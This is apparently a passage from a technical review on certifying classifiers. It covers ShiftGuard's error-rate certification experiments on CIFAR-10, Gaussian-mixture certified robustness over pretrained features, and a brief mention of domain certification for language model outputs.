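*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) examined whether feature distance helps certify an error rate. It trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and scored each prediction by its confidence, its entropy, the distance from its features to the mean of the predicted class, or a combination of these. It then used labelled calibration images to set rules for accepting predictions, so that with 95% certainty at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. The table gives the share of test images that each certified rule accepted.

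| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | None certified | None certified | 62.0% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | None certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

The certificate is demanding because it covers 315 candidate rules at once. With 250 images, a rule must accept at least 171 with no errors, or at least 220 with one error. On the 70% of test images ranked most reliable by each score, the error rate was 0.6% for entropy and 2.2% for distance. At those rates, a sample of 171 would contain about one error for entropy and four for distance, so distance had little chance of passing.

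Gogulapati trained one network from one random seed, used a simple distance that ignores correlations between features, and tested only genuine CIFAR-10 images. The result is evidence against using such a distance to catch ordinary mistakes, but the experiment didn't test whether it can detect images from outside CIFAR-10.

Densities over pretrained features can also support proofs of robustness. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) fit one Gaussian per class to the features of a pretrained encoder and assign each input to the class whose Gaussian fits it best. They prove that the assigned class stays the same for every input within a computed radius of the original. They also show that certified accuracy declines gradually as the features depart from Gaussian.

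This proof relies on the upper bound b, since small changes to an image must cause only small changes in its features. It places no lower bound on the encoder and doesn't limit confidence. In the two-dimensional example, such a classifier would assign (0, 1,000) to class A, and no change smaller than 2 could alter that decision. The certificate would be valid even though the input is far from both classes.

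*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) applies a second generative model to a language model's outputs, rather than its inputs, to bound what the language model produces. The bound is stronger when the second model gives less probability to text outside the intended domain.
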